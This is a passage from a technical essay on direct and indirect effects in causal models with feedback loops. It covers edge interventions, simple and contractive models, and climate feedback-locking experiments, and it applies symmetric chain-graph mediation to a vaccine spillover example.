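The equations for P and Q stay the same. P, Q and R take the same values as before, with or without an intervention on any of them. But do(W = 0) has the same effect as holding the arrow fixed. It leaves the same three equations, which have no solution at X = 1. In the enlarged model, the block for P, Q and R has a determinant of 0, so the model is not simple.

This is consistent with what Bongers and colleagues prove. They show that a simple model stays simple after a node intervention, making a twin copy, or marginalization (solving for some of the variables and substituting them out). They don't claim that it stays simple when variables are added, and the relay is a case where it doesn't. They also consider only interventions that set whole variables, though they remark that other kinds are "at least as relevant".

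Substituting W out of the enlarged model (marginalization) gives back the original one, and they prove that the two models then agree on every observation, intervention and counterfactual that concerns only the remaining variables. This makes the problem harder to detect, because no experiment on P, Q and R, however large, could reveal whether there is a relay between P and R.

In practice there is nearly always an intermediate variable, because most arrows summarize a chain of smaller steps. If P were a price and R a regulator's response to it, W could be the published figure that the regulator reads. Whether the model counts as simple then depends on whether its author included the published figure as a variable. The three-variable model guarantees an equilibrium when someone fixes the price or the regulator's response, but not when someone fixes the published figure.

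### When a solution remains but stability is lost

Sometimes the cut equations still have a solution, but the system never gets there. Suppose that Y sits in two loops, one through K that amplifies changes and one through S that opposes them:

Y = K + S + push

K = 1.2Y

S = −0.9Y

The gains are 1.2 and −0.9, which sum to 0.3. A steady push of one unit gives Y = 1 + 0.3Y, so Y = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43, and this equilibrium is stable.

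To find the part of the push's effect that does not depend on S, we hold the arrow from S to Y at its reference value of 0. The equations then give Y = 1 + 1.2Y, so Y = 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. An upward push appears to lower Y by 5 units. As in the earlier insomnia variant with a loop gain of 1.2, this value solves the equations but does not describe where the system goes.

In *Causal Discovery for Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2010) write the state after many rounds of updating as the series I + B + B² + … applied to the inputs, plus a high power of B applied to the starting values. Before the cut, the series converges and the starting values stop mattering, but after it the series fails to converge and the starting values continue to affect the state.

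Checking the principal minors would not have caught this. The determinant is 0.7 for Y, K and S together, −0.2 for Y and K, 1.9 for Y and S, and 1 for the rest. None is zero, so the model is simple, and it remains simple after the cut.

Intervening on a variable can also destroy stability. S has only one outgoing arrow, so setting S to 0 has the same result as holding that arrow fixed. Dash and Druzdzel prove something similar for a general class of equilibrium models. Each model has a set of variables whose manipulation makes the system unstable, so no equilibrium model of the manipulated system exists. They conclude that people should be cautious about causal reasoning from equilibrium models.

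Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes a related argument by Dash against causal models learned from equilibrium data. Some equilibrium systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when an experimenter fixes a certain variable and one for when the experimenter lets it vary. The second model wrongly predicts the effects of fixing the variable, but Weinberger sees no basis for preferring either model, and so does not treat these errors as a reason to reject the second.

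I find this convincing as a defence of using the equations for Y to describe the uncut system, where they correctly give 1.43. It helps less with mediation, because the effect that avoids S is defined by cutting the system, so a model that misdescribes the cut system will also get that effect wrong.

One could simply assume the problem away. Hyttinen (2010), in *Causal discovery for linear cyclic models with latent variables*, assumes that a model and all possible manipulated versions of it are stable, in the sense that the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. This excludes the example with Y, K and S, and also the one with P, Q and R. But if the manipulations are node interventions, it still does not protect single arrows. Consider

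V₁ = 0.4V₂ − 0.1V₄ + X

V₂ = V₁ + 0.36V₃

V₃ = V₂ + 0.4V₄

V₄ = V₃

With X = 1, the solution is V₁ = 2.4, V₂ = 6 and V₃ = V₄ = 10. The largest eigenvalue has size 0.93, and after any node intervention the largest is at most 0.87, so the model meets the assumption with some margin. Holding the arrow from V₄ to V₁ at its reference value of 0 leaves the model with no solution, because the last three equations together imply V₁ = 0.4V₂, while the first becomes V₁ = 0.4V₂ + 1.

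All of these failures occur only when loops overlap. If no two loops share a variable, holding an arrow removes one loop and leaves the others unchanged. Stability then depends only on the gain of each loop, a fact that *Local Causal Discovery with Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2024) uses. The insomnia example has one loop, so holding either of its arrows leaves a system with no loops. This is why holding the return arrow from anxiety to insomnia earlier caused disagreement about the size of the effect, but not about whether it existed.

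### Arrows that are safe to hold

Holding an arrow fixed can destroy the equilibrium when the arrow is inside a loop. The arrows from an outside treatment are not part of any loop, because nothing in the loops influences the treatment. In a linear model, sending different treatment values along these arrows changes only the constants in the equations and leaves the matrix B the same. So if the total effect exists and the equilibrium is stable, every treatment-edge effect also exists and has a stable equilibrium.

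Suppose X also raised R directly by 0.25. Sending the treatment only along the arrow to P would raise Q by 1, as before. Sending it only along the arrow to R would also raise Q by 1, and sending it along both would raise Q by 2. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define direct and indirect effects by edge interventions of this kind. Their condition that the treatment's components be separable still applies, but the loop adds no further obstacle.

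Holding one arrow fixed can destroy the equilibrium when the treatment changes how strongly the loop variables respond to each other. Let P = aQ + U and Q = bP, and suppose that X affects both coefficients. Without treatment (X = 0), a = 2 and b = 0.25, so the loop gain is 0.5. With treatment (X = 1), a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the gain is 0.25. The loop has an equilibrium when either treatment level reaches both variables. But if we send X = 0 along the arrow to P and X = 1 along the arrow to Q, then a = 2 and b = 0.5. The gain is exactly 1, and the equations have no solution unless U is zero.

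Inside a loop, it also matters whether we fix all of a variable's outgoing arrows or only some. If we assign a value to every arrow out of P, no loop can pass through P, and in a linear model this is as safe as setting P itself. For example, sending 1 from P to Q and 0 from P to R gives Q = 0.5 + 0.5Q, so Q = 1. The failure occurred when we fixed the value P sent to R but let Q keep responding to changes in P.

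### Locking feedbacks in a climate model

Climate scientists hold arrows inside loops fixed to measure how much each feedback contributes to global warming. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, and warmer air contains more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that causes more warming. Changes in clouds and in how much sunlight snow and ice reflect (the surface albedo) also form loops through temperature.

Mauritsen, Graversen and colleagues (2013), in *Climate feedback efficiency and synergy*, used the atmospheric model ECHAM6 with a simplified ocean 50 metres deep. They ran it for 50 years at the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide and 50 years at twice that level, and saved the water vapour, clouds and albedo every two simulated hours, each time the model calculated radiation. In later runs they replaced the current values with the saved ones, but only in the radiation calculation. The model's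 clouds still formed and rained, and its sea ice still froze and melted. This is close to a textbook edge intervention, because the arrow from water vapour to radiation carried saved values while water vapour's other arrows carried its current value.

Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the model by 2.91 K with all feedbacks free, but by only 1.00 K with water vapour, clouds and albedo locked to the pre-industrial run. The remaining 1.91 K therefore depends on the three feedbacks, and the experiments allow three ways of dividing it. One can impose a single feedback's values from the warmer run while the other two stay locked, lock a single feedback and see how much warming disappears, or free a single feedback and see how much appears. Mauritsen and colleagues list the temperatures on a poster with the same title as the paper, and the last two columns below follow by subtraction.

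| Feedback | Imposed (K) | Lost when only this one is locked (K) | Gained when only this one is free (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water vapour | 1.57 | 1.70 | 0.87 |
| Clouds | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Surface albedo | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sum, plus the 1.00 K without them | 2.93 | 3.70 | 2.09 |

Only the imposed contributions add up to the actual warming, to within 1%. They resemble the mediator-held split because each one measures the effect transmitted along the last arrow into the radiation calculation, whatever caused the water vapour or clouds to change. The other columns don't add up, as expected in a loop, because locking one feedback also removes the amplification it gave to the others, so the losses overlap.

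Amplification explains only part of the difference for clouds. If the feedbacks had the strengths found by imposing them and simply added together, locking clouds alone would reduce the warming by about 0.42 K, but it reduced the warming by 0.80 K. Mauritsen and colleagues attribute such gaps to interactions between the feedbacks, and find that clouds and water vapour together amplify warming by more than the sum of their separate effects. For albedo, the reduction was smaller than expected, at 0.20 K instead of about 0.38 K. The same model can therefore give either 0.19 K or 0.80 K as the amount of warming due to clouds.

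The locked model still reached an equilibrium because all three feedbacks amplify warming, so locking them made the climate more stable. The experiment left alone the main stabilizing loop, in which a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. Mauritsen and colleagues point out that disabling this loop would make the climate unstable. In their estimates, each degree of warming increases the heat lost to space by 3.45 watts per square metre through temperature, while the other three feedbacks together reduce the net loss by 2.29. Without the temperature term, the equilibrium formula would give a cooling of 3.45/2.29 ≈ 1.5 K for doubled carbon dioxide, which is the same kind of answer as the −5 for Y.

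Even safe locking disturbed the baseline. With carbon dioxide unchanged, locking all three feedbacks warmed the model by about 0.2 K, and locking only water vapour warmed it by 0.8 K. Under composition, holding a variable at its own reference value should change nothing. But the saved values came from different years than the weather they were combined with, so the radiation calculation could use clear skies while the model simulated a storm. Mauritsen and colleagues deliberately took each field from a different year. Otherwise, replacing only one field would have broken the natural correlation between clouds and water vapour, and that break would have looked like an effect.

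Holding an influence at its reference value is also different from removing it. In *The presence of clouds lowers climate sensitivity in the MPI-ESM1.2 climate model*, Mosso, Hocking and Mauritsen (2024) made clouds transparent to all radiation in a related model. Clouds cool the planet on balance, and the team estimated that the model would settle about 22 K warmer without them, so they had to dim the sun by 8.8% to keep a usable baseline. Doubling carbon dioxide then warmed the model by 4.29 K, compared with 2.84 K with normal clouds. Removing clouds increased the warming, whereas locking them had reduced it in the 2013 experiment. The increase was partly because the cloudless baseline had much more Southern Ocean sea ice to lose.

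## Restricting attention to uniquely solvable systems

One way to avoid missing, multiple and unstable equilibria is to allow only models in which they cannot occur. How strict this restriction must be depends on whether the effect requires setting whole variables or fixing the values passed along single arrows.

### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues take a subset O of the variables and treat everything else as given. The model is uniquely solvable for O if there is a function g such that, for almost every value of the noise and for every value of the variables outside O,

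the variables in O satisfy their own equations ⇔ O = g(variables outside O, noise).

"Almost every" allows exceptions with probability zero. The function g must also be measurable so that we can assign probabilities to its values, but Bongers and colleagues prove that g is measurable whenever the solution is unique. A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable for every subset O.

Ten variables have 1,023 nonempty subsets, but only single variables and subsets whose members all influence one another, directly or through other members, need checking. The running example needs three checks. The equation for insomnia (M) determines M, the equation for anxiety (Y) determines Y, and the two together have a unique solution because their determinant is 0.6, not zero. The model is therefore simple. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) points out that checking only the largest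 loop would not be enough, because a solvable loop can contain a smaller one that is not solvable. The earlier model with x₂, x₃ and x₄ is an example.

Bongers and colleagues give a physical example of a simple model, a row of masses joined by springs between two walls. At rest, each mass sits at a weighted average of its neighbours' positions, adjusted for the lengths of the springs. Wherever an experimenter pins some of the masses, each of the others has exactly one resting position.

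Their market model is not simple. Its equation for the price is P = P + (D − S), which holds when demand D equals supply S but does not determine P. If someone fixes both quantities, no price satisfies the equation when they differ, and every price does when they are equal. Some counterfactuals in this model are still unique. For example, if someone fixes supply at s′ instead of s, the price changes by (s′ − s)/a, where a is the effect of price on demand.

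The words "for every value of the variables outside O" matter. Bongers and colleagues present the following model as simple, with independent, normally distributed x₁ and x₂:

x₃ = x₁x₄ + U₃

x₄ = x₂x₃ + U₄

The loop gain x₁x₂ equals 1 with probability zero, so almost every individual has a unique solution. But if an experimenter sets x₁ and x₂ to 1, the equations give x₃ = x₃ + U₃ + U₄, which has no solution unless the noise terms cancel, so the model does not meet the definition of a simple model.

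### Why natural effects exist in a simple model

Bongers and colleagues prove that a simple model stays simple after a node intervention, marginalization or making a twin copy. A node intervention leaves a subset of the original equations, and the definition already covers every subset. Solving what remains after marginalization amounts to solving a larger subset of the original model. The twin model consists of two copies with no arrows between them, so any subset of it splits into one subset from each copy, and each part has its own unique solution.

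This is enough to define Pearl's natural effects. Setting the treatment X to 0 gives one value of M(0) for each individual. Setting X to 1 and M to a number m gives one value of Y(1, m), and substituting M(0) for m gives Y(1, M(0)). Composition, Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x), also holds, because the values that solve the model under do(X = x) also satisfy the equations that remain after setting M to M(x), and those equations have only one solution. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total effect if their averages are finite.

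The order of the quantifiers in the definition is important here, because M(0) differs between individuals and depends on their noise. Suppose we required only that, for each fixed m, almost every individual has a unique solution. The exceptional individuals could then be different for each m. Consider

M = U + X

Y = X + XY if M = U, and otherwise Y = X,

where X is 0 or 1 and U is normally distributed. The total effect of X on Y is 1. The controlled direct effect is also 1 at every level m, because U equals m with probability zero. But M(0) = U for everyone, so Y(1, M(0)) would have to satisfy Y = 1 + Y, and the natural direct effect exists for nobody. The definition of a simple model excludes this case by requiring that, for almost every individual, the solution is unique at all values of m at once.

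Simplicity does not guarantee a unique solution under edge interventions inside a loop, as the model with P, Q and R showed. In nonlinear models, it does not guarantee one even when the intervention only sends different treatment values along different arrows into a loop.

### Contractions

A stronger condition is that the equations form a contraction. Let f(x) be the values that the right-hand sides of all the equations give when we put in the values x. The equations are a contraction if there is a constant κ below 1 such that, for any two sets of values x and y and the same noise,

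distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ κ × distance between x and y.

In the running example, changing anxiety by d changes insomnia by 0.5d, and changing insomnia by d changes anxiety by 0.8d, so κ = 0.8.

Saha and colleagues prove that a contraction is always a simple model, provided each variable ranges over a closed set of real numbers. Their proof works for the Euclidean distance, the maximum norm (the largest difference in any one variable) and a family of related distances. If we hold the variables outside O fixed, the equations for O are still a contraction, since ignoring some variables cannot increase the distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem then applies. Each round of updating multiplies the distance between any two points by at most κ, so every run approaches the same point, which is the only solution.

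Methods for learning cyclic models from data often rely on the same theorem. *RECLAIM* (2026) restricts the equations it fits to contractions, and *SCOUT* (2026) assumes the equations are contractions before and after each intervention.

Saha and colleagues also study shift–scale interventions, which replace a right-hand side f by af + b. A node intervention is the special case a = 0. If every scale factor a is between −1 and 1, the twin model remains a contraction, so counterfactuals stay unique, and the same holds after any sequence of such interventions. Their example is a loop between consumption C and income I:

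C = 0.5I + 1 + noise

I = 0.4C + 0.5 + noise

A reform multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1. Average income rises from 1.125 to 2.048 and average consumption from 1.563 to 2.024. For a household with an income of 1 and consumption of 2, solving for its noise and then applying the reform gives an income of 1.952 and consumption of 2.476.

Scale factors above 1 are safe if the largest factor times κ is below 1. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the running example, it permits factors only up to 1.25, but multiplying the whole equation for insomnia by 2 raises the loop gain only to 0.8, and the loop still settles.

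A shift–scale intervention changes a whole right-hand side, so it cannot cut one of several arrows into a variable. Saha and colleagues note that their results extend to any intervention that preserves the contraction. In the maximum norm, every edge intervention does. For each variable i,

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ κ × largest |xⱼ − yⱼ| among the inputs that nobody holds

≤ κ × largest |xⱼ − yⱼ| among all variables.

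A held input is the same on both sides, so it contributes no difference. The argument covers any number of held arrows, at any values. Because it applies to each equation separately, it also covers different treatment values on different arrows, provided the same κ works at every treatment level.

In the Euclidean distance, an edge intervention can destroy a contraction. The following model is one, with κ ≈ 0.96:

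V₁ = 0.7V₃ + 0.65V₄

V₂ = 0.65V₃ − 0.7V₄

V₃ = 0.95V₁

V₄ = 0.95V₂

Holding the arrow from V₄ to V₂ fixed removes the only negative coefficient. Two loops remain, with gains of about 0.665 and 0.381. They share V₁ and V₃, and their gains sum to more than 1, so the equilibrium of the cut model is unstable. The theorem of Saha and colleagues applies to the original model, but its guarantee does not extend to the cut model.

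### Checking the arrows of a linear model

A drawback of the maximum norm is that whether the equations are a contraction can depend on the units. If we record insomnia in minutes instead of hours, the effect of anxiety on insomnia changes from 0.5 to 30, and the equations are no longer a contraction in that norm.

A linear model passes a test that does not depend on units if all eigenvalues of |B| are below 1 in size, where |B| is the coefficient matrix B with every entry replaced by its absolute value. *On Convergence Rate of the Gaussian Belief Propagation Algorithm for Markov Networks* (Zhang and Fu, 2019) describes two equivalent forms of this condition. One is that the absolute values of the contributions of all walks between any two variables have a finite sum. The other is that we can choose units in which the absolute coefficients in each equation add up to less than 1, which makes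 the equations a contraction in the maximum norm.

The first form means that any selection of walks has a finite sum, whatever order we add them in. The direct and indirect sums are therefore finite however we divide the walks between them. Without the condition, the sum over all walks can converge even when the sum over some of them does not. In the earlier model with V₁ = 0.4V₂ − 0.1V₄ + X, adding walks by length gives the correct total effect, but the walks that avoid the arrow from V₄ to V₁ have an infinite sum.

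The condition also still holds after any edge intervention. Holding an arrow sets one entry of |B| to zero, which cannot raise the largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries. No eigenvalue of B is larger in absolute value than the largest eigenvalue of |B|. The cut model therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and the system reaches it even if it updates in rounds.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue of \|B\| | Result | Stable equilibrium after every cut? |
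| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insomnia and anxiety, gain 0.4 | 0.632 | passes | yes |
| Insomnia and anxiety, gain −1.2 | 1.095 | fails | yes |
| P, Q and R | 1.107 | fails | no |
| Y, K and S | 1.449 | fails | no |

If every pair of loops in a model shares a variable, the test is whether the absolute loop gains sum to less than 1. For P, Q and R, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the model fails. The negative loop helps stabilize the full model, but the test counts its gain against the model because some cut might remove that loop or leave it as the only one.

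The spring model shows why the choice of units matters. With five masses and equal springs, each of the three inner masses sits at the average of its neighbours, so its two coefficients add up to 1 and the equations are not a contraction in the maximum norm. But the largest eigenvalue of |B| is 0.866, which is below 1, so the model passes and we could hold any of its arrows safely.

The test also gives the same answer whether or not the model includes a relay variable on an arrow, because a relay makes walks longer without changing their contributions. Simplicity can depend on whether the relay is included.

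The test extends to nonlinear models if each entry of the matrix is the largest rate at which one variable can respond to another, across all variable values and treatment levels. In the earlier example where the treatment changed the coefficients of a loop, the largest coefficients were 2 and 0.5, which multiply to 1, so the model fails the test. Sending different treatment values along the two arrows produced this combination.

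### Solving each loop as a block

Acyclification is a coarser repair that does not separate effects along routes inside loops. It replaces the equation of each variable in a loop with its solution in terms of the noise and the variables outside the loop, treating overlapping loops as one block. For the running example, this gives the solution found at the beginning. The arrow from M to Y is gone, so the whole effect of 0.933 counts as direct. Insomnia and anxiety are still correlated among people with the same workload, because each solution contains the noise terms of both variables.

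Bongers and colleagues prove that the collapsed model has the same solutions as the original, so observation cannot distinguish the two. Interventions on workload, which is outside the loop, also have the same effects in both models, but interventions inside the loop have different effects. For example, raising insomnia by one unit raises anxiety by 0.8 in the original model but does not change it in the collapsed one.

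Path-specific effects between blocks are unambiguous. Suppose that workload, insomnia and anxiety all affect days of sick leave L, and that L affects none of them:

L = 0.1X + 0.5M + 0.3Y

If we treat insomnia and anxiety as a single mediator with two components, the graph has no loop and the standard definitions apply. The effect of workload through this combined mediator is 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.933 = 0.613, and the direct effect is 0.1, which add up to the total effect of 0.713. This may be enough detail for an employer who wants to know how much sick leave comes from poor mental health in general.

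The arrows into the individual variables of a collapsed block can't be used in the same way. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, warn that acyclification adds arrows with no causal meaning. For example, if workload directly affected only anxiety, the collapsed model would still have an arrow from workload to insomnia. Mooij and Claassen instead use acyclification to prove that a standard algorithm for learning acyclic graphs from data also gives correct results for simple models with loops, under a further assumption about the independences in the data.

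Their version for graphs also lets us connect the variables of a block in several ways. Insomnia may point to anxiety, anxiety may point to insomnia, or the two may only share noise. If the noise is normally distributed with equal variance, all three graphs fit the running example's observations equally well. If insomnia points to anxiety, its coefficient is 1.04, the regression coefficient found earlier. An analyst would then report an indirect effect of 0.667 × 1.04 = 0.693 and a direct effect of 0.24. With either of the other two graphs, the indirect effect is zero. Neither 0.693 nor zero matches the indirect effect given by any of the three definitions for the original loop.

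Collapsing a loop is also different from deleting its arrows, although Dadgostari and Nazemi call the deletion "acyclifying". In their example, two agents each reduce their own activity by half of the other's. After accounting for each agent's own circumstances, the partial correlation between their activities is −0.80. A collapsed model reproduces this correlation through the shared noise, whereas a model without the arrows implies a correlation of zero.

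### The costs of the restriction

The restriction to simple models excludes every system with several equilibria, such as the motor that keeps running after someone releases the button, so the effect remains undefined for these systems. It also excludes the market model, even though that model has only one equilibrium.

The conditions that are easiest to check exclude still more systems. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic feedback systems have unique equilibria but are not contractions in some regions, and that κ is hard to establish for a simulator whose equations are unavailable. Dadgostari and Nazemi give the example of part of an electricity grid, where the largest eigenvalue has magnitude √(2c) and the determinant is 1 + 2c for a positive constant c. When c is 1, updating in rounds diverges, but the equations have exactly one solution.

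The insomnia model with a loop gain of −1.2 also fails the test on |B|, but its only problem is that it has no finite sum over walks. *Exact Inference on Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology using Path-Sums* (2014) shows, for a class of symmetric matrices, that another formula matches the sum over walks when that sum exists and still gives the correct total when it does not. An analyst who defines effects by solving equations rather than by adding up walks can therefore keep some of the models that the test rejects. For a model with few arrows, it may be better to check directly that each cut needed for the effect leaves a unique and stable equilibrium.

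Unique solvability also does not determine which definition of the indirect effect to use. The original insomnia model is simple, is a contraction in the maximum norm, and remains uniquely solvable under every edge intervention, but the three definitions give three different indirect effects.

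## Defining direct and indirect effects on the equilibrium itself

Defining the direct effect by holding the mediator fixed cuts the loop, because insomnia must stay at its reference value while workload rises. An alternative is to change only the inputs from outside the loop, let the whole system settle, and compare the equilibria. This approach leaves some questions about the mediator unanswerable, but an experiment on the intact system could measure every effect defined this way.

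### Splitting the treatment

In 2010, Robins and Richardson proposed replacing a treatment with components that can be set separately. *Modeling Interference Via Symmetric Treatment Decomposition* (Shpitser, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Andrews, 2017) illustrates this with smoking, which may harm health directly through smoke and indirectly through nicotine's effect on cardiovascular disease. Smokers get both components together, but a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke. Let A′ stand for nicotine and A″ for smoke. The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of smoking with cardiovascular disease at the level it would have without smoking. After the split, it becomes Y(A′ = 0, A″ = 1), the outcome of smoke without nicotine. This is an ordinary intervention on two variables and doesn't require combining values from two worlds.

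Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that researchers who split the treatment into components need not explain what it would mean to set the mediator, and that a future trial could randomize the components and test the claims about them. But the components must exist, or at least be conceivable, and each must directly affect only the variables its arrows point to in the model.

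The same paper illustrates this with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Trial participants randomly receive ivermectin or a placebo and have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. People outside the trial choose whether to take the drug and have no clinic. Being in the trial therefore has two components, and a health authority could open a clinic without randomizing the drug. But people who know about the clinic may be more willing to take ivermectin, so the clinic would also affect the mediator. Robins and colleagues note that, to avoid this, patients would have to decide about the drug before hearing of the clinic.

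In the running example, let X′ be the part of a higher workload that cuts into sleep, such as late hours, and let X″ be the pressure that causes anxiety directly:

M = 0.2X′ + 0.5Y

Y = 0.4X″ + 0.8M

The treatment-edge effects on anxiety are increases of 0.667 from pressure alone and 0.267 from late hours alone. Splitting the treatment into these two components cannot destroy the equilibrium, because both act from outside the loop.

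Splitting the treatment gives the same number as the nested counterfactual when there is no loop, but with a loop it replaces Pearl's natural direct effect (0.4 here) with a different quantity.

The loop also makes the split harder to check. In an acyclic model, researchers could give people pressure alone and confirm that their insomnia does not change. In the running example, insomnia would rise by 0.333 even with a perfect split, because anxiety disturbs sleep. To confirm that pressure has no direct effect on sleep, researchers would have to hold anxiety fixed.

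*Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (Lai, Yu and Huang, 2025) extends splitting to several mediators in a known order. With p mediators, it splits the treatment into either p + 1 components, one for each variable that the treatment acts on, or 2ᵖ components, one for each path. The split by path requires two counterfactual versions of the same mediator to be independent. A loop has no such order and has infinitely many walks, so the treatment can't be split into one component for each walk, though it can still be split into one for each arrow out of it.

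### A vaccine and two outcomes that affect each other

Shpitser and colleagues apply splitting to a trial in which one-year-olds at a day-care centre receive a vaccine against pneumococcus. The bacterium is common among children in day care, and mothers mostly catch it from their children. Let A be the child's vaccination, Y₁ the child's infection and Y₂ the mother's, each coded as 0 or 1. The effect of A on Y₂ is a spillover effect, because the mother receives no vaccine.

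The vaccine could protect the mother by keeping the child from becoming infected, which is the contagion effect, or indirect spillover effect. It could also make an infected child less likely to pass the infection on, which is the infectiousness effect, or direct spillover effect. VanderWeele and colleagues had defined both in 2012 by treating the child's infection as a mediator. Their contagion effect is

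E[Y₂(0, Y₁(1))] − E[Y₂(0, Y₁(0))],

where the first argument of Y₂ is the child's vaccination and the second is the child's infection.

Shpitser and colleagues consider this definition sensible when only the child can receive the vaccine, but they object that mothers also infect children. A trial that vaccinated mothers would need the same definition with the roles reversed. A single model would then have to support both definitions and satisfy the independence assumptions that analysts use to estimate the effects under each from data. Shpitser and colleagues argue that structural equations with a loop generally violate these assumptions.

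Estimating the mediator-held indirect effect requires M(1) to be independent of Y(0, m) for every m. This fails in the running example, where Y(0, m) = 0.8m + U₂ and M(1) also contains U₂, because whatever makes a person anxious also disturbs that person's sleep. The usual estimate then gives an indirect effect of 0.693 instead of 0.533. This objection is about estimation and does not show that Y(a, M(a′)) is meaningless in a loop, since the nested counterfactual still has a value in any simple model.

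Detailed records of who infected whom and when would remove the problem, but Shpitser and colleagues say such records are rarely available. They therefore look for a model of the final outcomes that doesn't place either person's outcome before the other's.

### One block with a symmetric link

A chain graph contains arrows and undirected links. A route that follows arrows forward and links in either direction must never return to its start if it includes an arrow. Variables connected by links form a block. The model specifies the joint distribution of each block given its causes, so it does not need to order the variables within the block.

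For the vaccine, the block contains Y₁ and Y₂. The component A′ has an arrow to the child's infection and A″ has an arrow to the mother's. Two restrictions define the model. Given the mother's state, the probability that the child is infected depends only on A′, and given the child's state, the probability that the mother is infected depends only on A″. Together they imply

P(y₁, y₂ | a′, a″) = φ₁₂(y₁, y₂) × φ₁(y₁, a′) × φ₂(y₂, a″) / Z(a′, a″).

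Each φ is a positive weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor φ₁₂ represents the link, and neither component of the treatment can change it.

Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations*, warn that chain graphs invite many "simple and apparently plausible, but ultimately fallacious" readings. They interpret the block as the long-run state of a process with feedback. One such process is the Gibbs sampler, which visits the variables in turn and redraws each from its distribution given the current values of its neighbours and direct causes. After many rounds, the proportion of time the sampler spends in each state matches the joint distribution.

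Suppose that in an unvaccinated family the child's probability of infection is 50% if the mother is healthy and 80% if she is infected. The mother's is 20% if the child is healthy and 50% if the child is infected. If both start healthy and we draw their statuses in turn, starting with the child, the probabilities of infection in the first round are 50% for the child and 35% for the mother. In the second round they are 60.5% and about 38%, and they converge to 61.5% and 38.5%.

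Because new random noise enters at every step, an individual family's values keep changing and only the distribution of values settles. In an equilibrium with fixed noise, each family's values would settle too.

### The symmetric mediation formula in numbers

Suppose A′ divides the child's odds of infection by four, whatever the mother's state, and A″ halves the mother's odds, whatever the child's state. The table gives the relative frequency of each kind of family under every combination of the components.

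| Components | Neither infected | Child only | Mother only | Both | Children infected | Mothers infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| A′ only | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| A″ only | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 57.1% | 23.8% |
| A′ and A″ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The real vaccine always delivers both components, so a trial shows only the first and last rows. The symmetric mediation formula supplies the others. It takes the weights from the two arms of the trial, combines them in the expression for the joint distribution, and adds up over the child's state:

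P(Y₂ = y₂ | a′, a″) = Σ over y₁ of φ₁₂(y₁, y₂) × φ₁(y₁, a′) × φ₂(y₂, a″) / Z(a′, a″).

For A′ alone, the child's odds of infection when the mother is healthy come from the vaccinated arm, and the mother's odds when the child is healthy come from the unvaccinated arm. Both are 2 to 8. The link makes families with two infections four times as common as they would be if the infections were independent. This gives 8 × ¼ × ¼ × 4 = 2, the last frequency in the second row.

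The vaccine lowers mothers' infections by 21.8 percentage points in total. Turning on A′ first lowers them by 9.9 points, which is the contagion effect, and then adding A″ lowers them by another 11.9 points, which is the infectiousness effect. (The paper's formulas swap these two labels relative to its description of the components.) Turning on A″ first would give 14.7 points for infectiousness and 7.1 for contagion, because the two components interact on the percentage scale. Pearl's natural effects depend on the order in the same way.

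The ordinary mediation formula would give slightly different numbers for the same trial. It averages the unvaccinated mothers' risks, 20% with a healthy child and 50% with an infected one, using the shares of vaccinated children who are healthy (75%) and infected (25%). The result is 27.5%, so contagion accounts for 11.0 points and infectiousness for 10.8, which reverses their ranking. The numbers differ because the ordinary formula uses the child's infection rate under the full vaccine, which includes children's benefit from having healthier mothers. In the symmetric formula, that benefit belongs to A″. The mediator-held and treatment-edge definitions differ in the same way, but this model has no structural equations for the individual outcomes.

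### A restriction that data can reject

In an acyclic model, a trial of the unsplit treatment cannot show whether the treatment divides into components that act along separate arrows. The chain-graph version is more testable. Because the factor φ₁₂ does not depend on the treatment, the odds ratio between the two infections must be the same with and without the vaccine. In the table, this ratio is (8 × 8)/(8 × 2) = 4 in the first row and (8 × 1)/(2 × 1) = 4 in the last.

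Shpitser and colleagues see this as an advantage because a standard likelihood-ratio test can reject the model. A rejection would mean that no trial could split the treatment as the graph requires, and the two estimated parts would generally not add up to the spillover effect. Passing the test does not prove that the split exists. The paper proposes two estimators but applies neither to data.

The restriction fits poorly with the example that motivates it. If the second component only makes an infected child less contagious, it doesn't protect the mother of a healthy child. Vaccinated families might then occur with frequencies of 8, 2, 2 and 1. The odds ratio falls to (8 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 2, and data from a large enough trial would lead us to reject the model. The model allows an infectiousness effect only if the vaccine changes the mother's odds by the same factor whether or not the child is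 infected. That could hold approximately if some children who are healthy at the final check had infected their mothers earlier and recovered, but the way the vaccine works gives no reason to expect it.

The trouble arises because the link has the same strength in both directions. Suppose we nevertheless run a sampler in which vaccinated children pass the infection on less easily but catch it from their mothers as easily as before. The mother's odds double if her child is infected, and the child's odds quadruple if the mother is infected. No joint distribution has both properties. The sampler still settles into a repeating pattern, but mother and child are both infected in 11.8% of cases just after the child's update and in 9.0% just after the mother's.

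### Setting one variable inside the block

Shpitser and colleagues allow interventions only on whole blocks. This restriction does not affect their decomposition, since A′ and A″ lie outside the block, but it excludes questions such as how many mothers would be infected if someone kept their children healthy.

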